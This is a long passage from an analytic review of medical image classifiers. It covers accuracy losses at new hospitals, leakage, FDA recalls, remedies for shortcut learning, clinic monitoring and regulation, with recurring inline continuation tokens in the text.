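Some loss of performance seems normal when any prediction program moves to new patients, so a fall in AUC doesn't prove that a program relied on a shortcut. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* covers programs that predict outcomes such as death in intensive care, where rulers and X-ray markers play no part. Their AUC fell by an average of 0.037 at new hospitals. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%, almost the same pattern as in radiology.

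Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with how much the programs' performance fell. They could have missed a moderate association because they had only 86 programs, which differed widely. Still, a hospital could not have used the characteristics they examined to predict which programs would do badly elsewhere.

The few rises in performance on external images need as much caution as the falls. Yu and colleagues warn that a program may do better on external images because some of them were also in its training data, or because the images are unrepresentative. Pearson reports in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* that, in one case, the external images came from a public collection of breast ultrasound scans that contained very straightforward examples.

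Nearly half of the 86 programs examined the chest, and almost three-quarters used X-rays or CT scans. AuntMinnie reports that only three of the studies collected any data prospectively. The 81% figure therefore applies to published radiology programs on mostly stored images, and the share could differ for skin or eye programs.

### What other reviews found

A newer review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), adds little because only six of the 318 records screened qualified. It searched for studies from January 2022 to June 2025 that reported both internal and external tests of programs for CT or MRI. The median fall in AUC from internal to external tests was about 0.03.

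Suleman and colleagues conclude that specificity falls most, but their table only weakly supports this. Four of the six studies reported specificity for both tests. It rose in two and fell by one percentage point in another. In the fourth, a study of neck fractures, it fell from 94% to 70%. That study included 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without, so the drop amounts to about 12 more false alarms. The patients were also older than those in the training data, and wear in the spine had also caused most of the false alarms from Aidoc's neck-fracture program.

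Reviews of single diseases give mixed results on whether accuracy falls in external tests. In *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, average sensitivity was 89% in internal tests and 83% in external ones, while specificity was about the same. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* covers age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. Sensitivity was 90% in studies without external validation and 91% in studies with it, and specificity was 91% and 94%. Both reviews compare different programs in different studies, which is weaker evidence than comparing internal and external tests of the same program. For example, teams may be more willing to attempt an external test when they already have a good program.

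The problem shows little sign of fading. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reviews programs that predict how well a tumour will respond to treatment. Between 2019 and 2026, AUCs rose slightly in internal tests but fell in external ones. Later teams may have chosen harder external tests, though, and predicting a response to treatment is a different task from diagnosis.

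Many programs never had an external test. *Radiology artificial intelligence* reviewed 535 papers on deep learning from 2015 to 2019, of which 98% were retrospective. Only 77 included an external test that the reviewers could compare directly with an internal one, and in those, performance was on average 6% lower on the external test.

Some studies report good results on outside patients. Santos and Amorim-Lopes (2025), in *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, found 56 cancer studies that included both an external test and some measure of the program's usefulness. Clinicians generally did better with a program's help. The search began with 4,023 abstracts, but the proportion included does not show how often programs succeed, because the review excluded most journals and many of the abstracts were about other topics.

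### COVID-19 programs

The harshest review, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020), covers papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described new programs for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans.

| Stage of the review | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,212 |
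| Relevant, judging by title and abstract | 415 |
| Relevant after a full reading | 319 |
| Described well enough for detailed review | 61 |
| Judged to be of potential clinical use | 0 |

The journal version counts 62 papers in the detailed review and reaches the same conclusion.

Most of the 2,212 papers were duplicates or off topic, so the figures do not mean that 2,212 programs failed. Roberts and colleagues excluded 258 papers, including some good ones in leading journals, because they left out details that another team would need to repeat the work. They based the count of zero on the published evidence and did not run the programs on new patients, so a few may have worked even though their developers had not shown it.

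In 45 of the remaining 61 papers, the choice of patients created a high risk of bias. Sixteen papers used a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as a comparison group, usually without mentioning the patients' ages. A program trained to separate those X-rays from X-rays of adults with COVID-19 can score well by recognising children. Some public collections also let anyone upload an image labelled as COVID-19, so the developers could not know whether the patients had the disease.

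Testing was also weak. In 47 of the 61 papers, the developers used only internal validation. Almost none of the papers that reported sensitivity and specificity on a single test set gave the threshold, so a hospital could not have reproduced the figures even with the same program.

Shortcuts like the X-ray markers that DeGrave and colleagues found were only one of several problems in the COVID-19 papers. These papers are probably not typical of medical imaging research, because researchers were working in a hurry with few images of a new disease. But teams in less hurried fields also use public image collections, which can cause another fault that Roberts and colleagues found, overlap between training and test images.

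### How leakage inflates accuracy

Leakage occurs when a program receives information about the test answers during training, most simply because the same image is in both the training and test sets. Roberts and colleagues use the name "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from other collections and published under a new name. The makers of one such dataset combined several collections without realising that one of them already contained another. In one of the 61 papers, the developers claimed external validation on a dataset that included both collections they had trained on.

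In this invented example, 30% of the test images were also in the training set. A program can reproduce the answer for an image it was trained on, so these leaked images raise its score without making it any better at diagnosis. They can also lead developers to choose the wrong program.

| | Accuracy on leaked images | Accuracy on new images | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100% | 75% | 82.5% |
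| Network B | 85% | 80% | 81.5% |

Both measured figures are too high, but network A's is more inflated because it has memorised more. A developer would choose network A, although network B performs better on new patients.

Even after a developer removes identical files, the training and test sets can contain different images of the same disease in the same person. A CT scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices look almost alike. If a developer treats each slice as a separate case and divides the slices at random, nearly every slice in the test set will have a close neighbour in the training set. Roberts and colleagues therefore want developers to explain how they kept all of a patient's images in the same set.

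Skin research has the same risk. The 2019 ISIC competition images include HAM10000, so a team that trained a program on them and then used HAM10000 as an outside test would be testing the program on its own training data.

Popular image collections can produce misleading results even when every team separates its images correctly. Suppose 100 teams build equally good programs, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and test them on the same 500 images. If their errors were independent, the luckiest program would score about 84.5%. Its developers would probably publish that score as a record, and other teams would copy a method no better than the rest. The effect would be smaller in practice because errors on the same images are not fully independent. Still, Roberts and colleagues warn of this kind of overfitting by a whole research community.

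Even studies judged relevant to clinical practice sometimes rely on small public image collections. *Artificial intelligence for skin cancer detection and classification for clinical environment* (Furriel, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) selected 18 of 303 studies as relevant to real clinics. Three of these used the same public set of 200 dermoscopic images, only 40 of which showed melanomas. Another used 83 photographs collected from the internet.

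### Recalls of products on sale

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, but does not have to test it prospectively on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that 78% of the cleared devices are for radiology.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event, so one fault could produce several events.

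The manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. The first category combines wrong diagnoses with wrong measurements and covers every type of AI device in the study, not only image classifiers, so 109 is not a count of missed diagnoses. Another 27 events involved physical or biochemical hazards, which a program that only reads images is unlikely to cause.

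*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 and makes it easier to separate software from equipment. Most of these were presumably also among the 950 devices, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
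| All | 903 | 43 (4.8%) |
| Radiology | 692 | 30 (4.3%) |
| Software sold on its own | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with equipment | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

At most 14 of the 43 recalled devices were image classifiers sold as separate software, and probably fewer, because the separate software category also includes programs that measure organs or improve images. The high recall rate for devices that combine software and hardware may have little to do with AI, since a scanner can also have a faulty cable or an overheating part.

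Ren and colleagues also collected problem reports from the FDA's adverse-event database, to which manufacturers must report and doctors may, and from safety notices in 18 European countries. They coded three relevant kinds of problem separately:

- Software faults, reported for 38 devices, 11 of which were recalled
- Wrong or unexpected output, reported for 26 devices, 10 of which were recalled
- Use that differed from what the manufacturer expected, reported for 31 devices, 12 of which were recalled

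Of these, unexpected output is the closest to a diagnostic error, but that code doesn't show whether a network misread an image or an ordinary bug displayed the wrong number. Ren and colleagues write that problems of use triggered recalls most often. Their data don't support this, because the counts of 12, 11 and 10 are nearly equal, one device could have several codes, and a reported problem was not necessarily the reason for the recall.

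Both teams examined whether clinically tested devices are recalled less often. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. In Ren and colleagues' data, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The difference shrank after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, especially whether the device included equipment. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for equipment, which may explain part of their result.

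Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. They suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products quickly. Another possibility is that these companies sell more units, so more customers can notice a fault.

### Why the true failure rate is uncertain

Publication can make the failure rate look lower or higher than it is. A company has little reason to publish a test in which its own program did badly, while an outside researcher may find a dramatic failure easier to publish than an unremarkable success.

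| | Programs with a large fall in accuracy | Other programs | Large falls among published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers hide failures | 40, of which 12 published | 60, of which 48 published | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Researchers favour failures | 10, of which 9 published | 90, of which 36 published | 9 of 45 (20%) |

The published share is the same in both rows, although the true share is 40% in one and 10% in the other. Yu and colleagues found a large fall in 24% of programs, but this figure has the same uncertainty, and they list publication bias as a possible limit of their review. The figure is probably too low, because developers usually report internal and external results together in their own papers. The review of intensive-care programs found no obvious publication bias, but such a check can easily miss unpublished tests.

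Official records depend on somebody noticing a problem and connecting it to the product, which is harder when a program misses a tumour than when a machine stops working. Suppose half of all missed cancers are later found at the hospital that missed them, staff look back at the old image in 30% of those cases, they discover in 30% of those reviews that a program had cleared the image, and they report 20% of what they discover. Out of 1,000 missed cancers, nine would reach the official records. Staff may also blame the doctor who read the image, since most programs only advise.

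The recall data suggest that such gaps are real. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching report in either the American database or the European notices. The researchers searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed reports filed under a different product name. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that were not labelled as recalls, so a threshold change like the one Mia needed in Scotland could be missing from their data.

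Official records can also make AI seem more dangerous than it is. If a scanner with a built-in classifier overheats, the report counts as a problem with an AI-enabled device even though the classifier worked correctly.

Neither recall study counts injuries or deaths. A recall shows that a product had a fault or broke a rule, but not that it hurt anyone. In studies of image classifiers in use, the recorded burdens on patients are mostly unnecessary appointments, such as the extra visits for benign lesions in the Dutch app trial and the journeys Thai patients made because a system had rejected their photographs. Most of the evidence on missed disease comes from stored images or from studies in which doctors also checked the patients, so those errors did not usually delay anyone's treatment. It is unknown how many patients have been harmed by a classifier's wrong answer, and the recall data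 give little indication of whether the number is small or large.

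## Tests of remedies and the checks now required

Developers can try to remove a shortcut from the images or from the training, and clinics can try to catch the errors that remain. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and most of those that researchers have tested work only if somebody has already found and labelled the misleading cue.

### Removing artefacts from the images

The most direct remedy is to remove the misleading part of the picture. Cropping worked well against ink in Winkler's study, but hair, gel bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion.

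Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, so that every picture had the same background. The AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.815 on held-out ISIC images and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the Atlas, an outside collection. If the background had contained only shortcuts peculiar to ISIC, erasing it should not have hurt the results on the Atlas. Either the surrounding skin contains information that is useful in both collections, or the erasing damaged the images. The second explanation is plausible because a program, not a person, had outlined the Atlas lesions.

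The same experiment helps explain the team's 2019 finding that networks could classify lesions hidden behind black boxes. With the background erased as well, leaving little more than a black box on a uniform background, the AUC was still 0.60. The size and position of the box must have carried some information about the lesion's class.

The researchers also labelled seven artefacts by hand in 3,466 images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. Networks could detect rulers and ink with an AUC of 0.98. Even with 90% of each picture covered, they reached 0.88 for rulers and 0.81 for ink. But none of the seven artefacts was strongly correlated with malignancy. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a network might combine many weak cues, but they think it more likely that it relies mainly on things people can't see, such as small differences between cameras,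 which cropping can't remove.

### Giving rare combinations more weight

Developers can also keep the images and change how much each one counts in training. In the invented set of 1,000 photographs used earlier, rulers appeared beside 60% of the malignant lesions and 10% of the benign ones. Reweighting removes that association by giving each image the weight

*w* = *p*(diagnosis) × *p*(cue) ÷ *p*(diagnosis and cue together).

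| | Photographs | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 120 | 0.33 | 40 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Benign, ruler | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Benign, no ruler | 720 | 0.89 | 640 |

After weighting, 20% of the lesions are malignant whether or not there is a ruler, so using the ruler as a cue no longer lowers the loss. Developers can get the same effect by rebalancing, which means training the network on extra copies of the rare combinations.

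A drawback of reweighting is that training depends more heavily on fewer images. The 80 malignant lesions without a ruler now carry four-fifths of the weight for cancer, so any peculiarity they share has much more influence on training. Reweighting also needs at least some images of every combination, so it could not have corrected the COVID-19 datasets in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another.

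### Training a network to ignore a cue

Adversarial removal adds a second classifier, which tries to detect the ruler from the values inside the main network. The main network is trained to diagnose the lesion and to make the second classifier fail:

*L* = *L*(diagnosis) − λ × *L*(ruler)

The minus sign means that the main network's loss falls when the ruler becomes harder to detect, and λ sets the weight of this effect. But rulers and cancer are correlated in the training data, so features that correctly identify a cancer also indicate that a ruler is likely. Removing all information about the ruler would therefore remove some information about the diagnosis.

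Feature disentanglement divides the network's internal values into two parts, one for the diagnosis (*z*₁) and one for the cue (*z*₂). Training penalises any statistical dependence *D* between them:

*L* = *L*(diagnosis from *z*₁) + *L*(cue from *z*₂) + λ × *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

Bissoto and colleagues tested adversarial removal on "trap sets". They strengthened the association between the seven artefacts and malignancy in the training images and reversed it in the test images, so a network that relied on the artefacts would do badly. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.447 on the trap test, worse than chance. Adversarial removal raised this only to 0.514, while erasing the background raised it to 0.624.

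On the Atlas, which was not designed to mislead the classifier, adversarial removal raised the same network's score from 0.722 to 0.760 on dermoscopic images and from 0.658 to 0.682 on ordinary photographs. The paper reports a larger gain on photographs, from 0.634 to 0.701, but that comparison uses two different network designs, which may account for part of the gain. Using more images, with artefact labels supplied by a program, did not help.

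Müller and Berens compared these methods more systematically in their 2026 benchmark. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, with the patient's sex as the misleading cue. Another was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in retinal scans, with an artificial pattern that the researchers had added as the cue. The cue matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images and conflicted with it in 95% of those in the hardest test. Distance correlation and mutual information are two measures of the dependence *D*.

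| Method | AUC, chest X-rays | AUC, retinal scans | Training time, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 minutes |
| Adversarial removal | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 minutes |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 minutes |

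On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well as any other method and was the quickest to train. Disentanglement added a benefit only on the retinal scans. When sex and disease nearly always match, separating them also removes information about the disease. Adversarial removal struggles for this reason, and it is probably also why distance correlation failed on the X-rays when used alone. Rebalancing removes this conflict, but the explanation is incomplete because mutual information worked without rebalancing.

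The methods also differed in how much information about the patient's sex they left in the chest X-ray network, which the AUC does not measure. With no remedy, a simple program could identify the patient's sex from the diagnostic part of the network 85% of the time. This fell to 67% after rebalancing and to 54%, close to guessing, after rebalancing with distance correlation. A network that still encodes sex may not be using it, but it could start to if developers retrain it on unbalanced data.

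This test favoured the remedies because there was only one yes-or-no cue, and the researchers knew its value for every training image. The gains were often small when the association was weaker. Müller and Berens also warn, citing DeGrave's COVID-19 study, that a network prevented from using one shortcut may switch to another.

Skin-tone labels can be hard to get. The ISIC archive had none, so *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) used a program to estimate skin tone and then trained networks to ignore it. One method improved performance on the Atlas photographs by 14.8%. The paper treats this as possible evidence of less skin-tone bias, because those photographs seem to include more dark skin. But the program's labels were often wrong and the origin of the photographs is unknown, so the gain could have come from better generalisation of any kind.

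### Learning from a small clean collection

Labelling every image for every suspected cue is expensive. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, tried to reduce that work by cleaning only a small part of the data. They trained one network, the teacher, on a subset without the cue. A second network, the student, then learned from the remaining contaminated images. Small classifiers attached at several depths recorded what each network would have predicted at that point, and the student's loss rose whenever its predictions differed from the teacher's:

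*L* = *L*(labels) + Σ *D*(student's prediction, teacher's prediction)

Here *D* measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and the sum covers the chosen depths and the final output.

The researchers tested the method on skin images from the 2017 ISIC competition and on X-rays of collapsed lungs from CheXpert. They added an artificial cue, either faint noise over the whole image or a small square, to the training images of one class. They then compared the network's sensitivity on test images where the cue matched the diagnosis with its sensitivity on those where it conflicted.

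In the most extreme case, the noise matched the diagnosis in every training image. An ordinary network then had a sensitivity gap of 100 percentage points on the skin images, because it found every positive case where the noise agreed with the diagnosis and none where it didn't. With the teacher, the gap fell to 7 points and the AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.78. On the chest X-rays, the gap fell from 100 points to 38. When the student matched only the teacher's final output, the gap on the skin images was still 81 points, so most of the reduction there came from the guidance at intermediate depths.

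The skin task is a poor test of cancer detection because it grouped melanomas with harmless seborrheic keratoses as "malignant". This does not invalidate the comparison between training methods, but the competing methods apparently trained only on contaminated images, so some of the teacher's advantage may reflect access to clean ones.

In the main experiments the teacher used 20% of the data, but a teacher with 5%, or 56 skin images, also reduced the bias noticeably. Someone has to know which misleading cues to remove from the teacher's images, however. In an X-ray test, the student did visibly worse when noise or a square in a fixed position remained in just 5% of the teacher's positive images. Boland and colleagues recommend removing the most obvious cues first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos.

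Other methods try to locate a cue or to direct the network towards the lesion. Achara and colleagues divide images into regions and rank them by their importance to three networks: the suspect network, one trained on balanced data and one trained to recognise the suspected attribute, such as sex. The suspect network may be using the same cue as the attribute network if their rankings are more alike than they should be. This method can work for cues that people can't see, but it needs labels for the attribute and depends on heat maps, which can be misleading.

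Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, found that a newer type of network could classify breast ultrasound images reliably while its highest-scoring regions lay outside the tumour. They report that training it beforehand with tumour outlines or matching text moved its attention towards the tumour. As with heat maps, this shift does not show what the network was responding to there.

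### Putting both groups on the same scale

Kina and Petersen propose leaving the trained network alone and correcting its scores. They convert the scores of images with and without the cue to one common prevalence. If *r* is the original score, *a* the prevalence in the image's own group and *b* the common prevalence, the corrected score is

(*b*/*a*) *r* ÷ [(*b*/*a*) *r* + ((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) (1 − *r*)].

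In the ruler example, *a* is 60% with a ruler and 10% without. With *b* set at 20%, the correction lowers the score of a lesion beside a ruler from 60% to 20% and raises the score of a lesion without one from 31% to 50%. These are the scores the two lesions should have had in the earlier calculation. In practice, the researchers fit a separate correction curve for each group on validation images, weighted so that diseased and healthy cases count equally.

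The method was tested on chest X-rays, with collapsed lung as the diagnosis and chest drains as the misleading cue. On X-rays where the cue pointed to the wrong diagnosis, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.23, and the method raised it to 0.73. On X-rays where the cue pointed to the right diagnosis, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, so most of the original near-perfect result had come from the drain. The method beat the other remedies in the comparison, including ones that retrain part of the network. But the test set contained only 100 X-rays, and repeating the training ten times did not make up for the small sample.

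The correction also does less for untreated patients than the rise from 0.23 to 0.73 suggests. It raises the scores of all X-rays without a drain but does not reorder them, so the AUC would stay the same in an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet. For a clinic with a fixed threshold, the correction would have the same effect as lowering the threshold.

The method also requires knowing whether each new X-ray shows a drain. The researchers used a program to label the drains in CheXpert and discarded the images with uncertain labels, but a hospital can't exclude patients for that reason. If the cue carries the same real information in the clinic as it did in training, correcting for it makes the scores worse.

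### Rejecting poor or unfamiliar images

Clinics can't retrain a product they have bought, but they can refuse to use it on some images. An image-quality gate rejects photographs that are too dark or blurred. In the Thai eye clinics, patients had to make long journeys when their photographs were rejected. A gate would not have stopped the errors caused by rulers, ink or chest drains, because images that contain them can be sharp.

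If a patient has several photographs, a program could choose the best one to classify. Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues (2026), in *Picking the Right Image to Classify*, tested this with nine networks on six collections of skin images. On average, two pictures of the same case received different diagnoses half the time. Always choosing a correctly classified picture when there was one would have raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, by about 20 percentage points. Choosing the picture on which the network was most confident raised it by 3.7 points, and the best selection method tested raised it by 4.4.

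The 20-point gain is not a realistic target, because the rule that achieves it requires knowing the diagnosis in advance. Even a program that was right half the time by luck would get at least one of three independent pictures right in 87.5% of cases. Averaging the probabilities from all of a patient's pictures is more useful. It also gained 4.4 points, and it requires no additional labels. Clinics that already take several photographs could do this at little cost.

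Detecting unfamiliar images is harder than detecting blurred ones. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 40 methods for recognising images unlike the training data. They trained skin classifiers on ISIC images without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested whether the methods flagged images containing ink or charts. Most methods detected artefacts better when their colour resembled that of the lesions. For one common method, the AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The researchers ruled out other differences between the images by recolouring the charts in the same pictures.

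Their explanation is that many methods give little weight to properties, such as colour, that vary widely among the training images. They class purple among the colours that are harder to detect, so a gate of this kind might let through the purple ink from Winkler's study.

A program can also decline to answer when it is uncertain. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested this with MedGemma-4B, a Google model that takes images and text. The researchers covered the lesion in 200 skin images, which left nothing to diagnose, but the model still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually basal cell carcinoma. When the researchers told it to describe the picture first, it declined to diagnose 72%. The new wording helped considerably, but the model still diagnosed 56 lesions that it could not see. The test also provides little evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar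 diseases.

Researchers usually judge abstention by plotting a program's accuracy on the images it answers against the share it answers, as *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) does for fetal ultrasound. Accuracy on this plot can rise even when the program misses just as many serious cases. Suppose a program misclassifies 20 of 50 melanomas and 80 of 950 moles, so it is right 90% of the time. If it declines to answer for 200 moles, including 60 it would have misclassified, its accuracy on the remaining 800 lesions rises to 95%, but it still misses the same 20 melanomas.

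### Testing and monitoring in the clinic

A hospital can run a program on its own patients before anyone acts on the results. Such a test showed that Mia's preset threshold was wrong for the Scottish machines. A similar test would have shown that the HAM10000 network's original threshold was unsuitable for Stanford's photographs.

A test of sensitivity needs enough confirmed cancers. Suppose a company claims that its program finds 95% of melanomas, and a clinic wants to know whether it finds only 85% of those in the clinic's own patients. The clinic can decide in advance to stop using the program if it misses a certain number of confirmed melanomas. The table gives the chance that the clinic would stop if the true sensitivity were 95% and if it were 85%, calculated from the binomial distribution.

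| Confirmed melanomas | Stop after | Chance of stopping if sensitivity is 95% | Chance of stopping if sensitivity is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 misses | 2% | 35% |
| 60 | 7 misses | 3% | 82% |
| 100 | 10 misses | 3% | 94% |

The clinic therefore needs roughly 60 confirmed melanomas. If one lesion in 20 is a melanoma, it would have to follow about 1,200 lesions to a reliable diagnosis, including those the program cleared. If the rate is one in 100, it would have to follow about 6,000. Separate results for each camera, or for patients with dark skin, would require about 60 melanomas in each group. The ADAE study had 95 melanomas, which is enough, but the DEXI study had only 14. Few single clinics could collect 60 quickly, so several clinics with the same equipment would have to combine their results.

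A clinic also needs confirmed cases to reset the threshold. If it sets the threshold to catch 95% of 20 melanomas, the result depends on the one or two lowest-scoring cases, and the next 20 melanomas may have quite different scores.

Monitoring how often a program flags cases is much quicker because it needs no diagnoses. On one of the main Scottish mammography machines, which screened about 87 women a week, the software upgrade would have raised weekly recalls from about 9 to about 26. A drop in the recall rate from 10% to 5% would take longer to distinguish from chance.

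A program can perform badly even when its flag rate is stable. If a clinic has always photographed every lesion with a ruler, the rate will be too high from the first day and will not change. A program could also miss more cancers while raising more false alarms, leaving the number of flags about the same. Rerunning the program on a fixed set of stored images would reveal an unannounced change to the program, but not a change to the camera, because the images were taken before that change.

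### What authors should disclose

Several guidelines list what a study should report. CLEAR Derm (2022), from an ISIC working group, has 25 items for research on skin images. TRIPOD+AI (2024) has 27 items for prediction models in medicine. STARD-AI (2025) adapts an established checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. The table matches some of their items to problems described earlier.

| What authors should report | Guideline | Problem it could have exposed |
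|---|---|---|
| Artefacts in the images | CLEAR Derm | Rulers in the Stanford photographs |
| Patients' skin tones, and who judged them | CLEAR Derm | No results by skin tone in the 2017 Stanford paper |
| The threshold, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance | STARD-AI | COVID-19 papers that gave no threshold |
| Missing and inconclusive results | STARD-AI | The 22 lesions apparently left out of the DEXI figures |
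| Where the patients came from, and how the training and test groups differ | TRIPOD+AI | Children's X-rays used as a comparison for adults with COVID-19 |

These items make problems easier for reviewers to see, but they don't prevent them. Authors could truthfully write that some photographs contain rulers without counting how many of those photographs are in each diagnostic group, and that count would reveal the shortcut. Authors also can't disclose a cue they haven't noticed, such as a difference in file compression. The guidelines apply only to papers, so they don't affect a company that publishes nothing about its skin app.

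### Device rules in the United States and the European Union

American companies have usually needed a new FDA review before making a significant change to a medical device. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 describes an alternative for AI products, the predetermined change control plan. The plan sets out the changes the company intends to make, the tests each new version must pass and the likely risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission each time.

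A good plan could address the underspecification problem that D'Amour's team found, in which identically trained copies behaved differently on an unfamiliar camera. The company would have to test every retrained version on images from several cameras, including some absent from the training data, because the usual internal test would not reveal the difference. The plan covers only changes to the company's own product, so it would not have caught the Scottish failure, which followed an upgrade to another company's machine.

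In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, including how to detect a decline and what should trigger a response. These questions are closer to what happened in Scotland, but the request does not require anyone to act.

The EU's AI Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Its maker will have to manage known risks, examine the training data for possible biases, keep records, provide for human oversight, show that the product is accurate and robust, and monitor it after sale. Checking the training data might have revealed the excess of rulers in malignant photographs or the drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, if someone had thought to count them. Anthony and colleagues note that recent American and European guidance also stresses the need to handle inputs unlike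 the training data, but current methods for detecting such inputs are unreliable.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. Until then, the EU's medical device rules still require makers to evaluate their products clinically and monitor them after sale.
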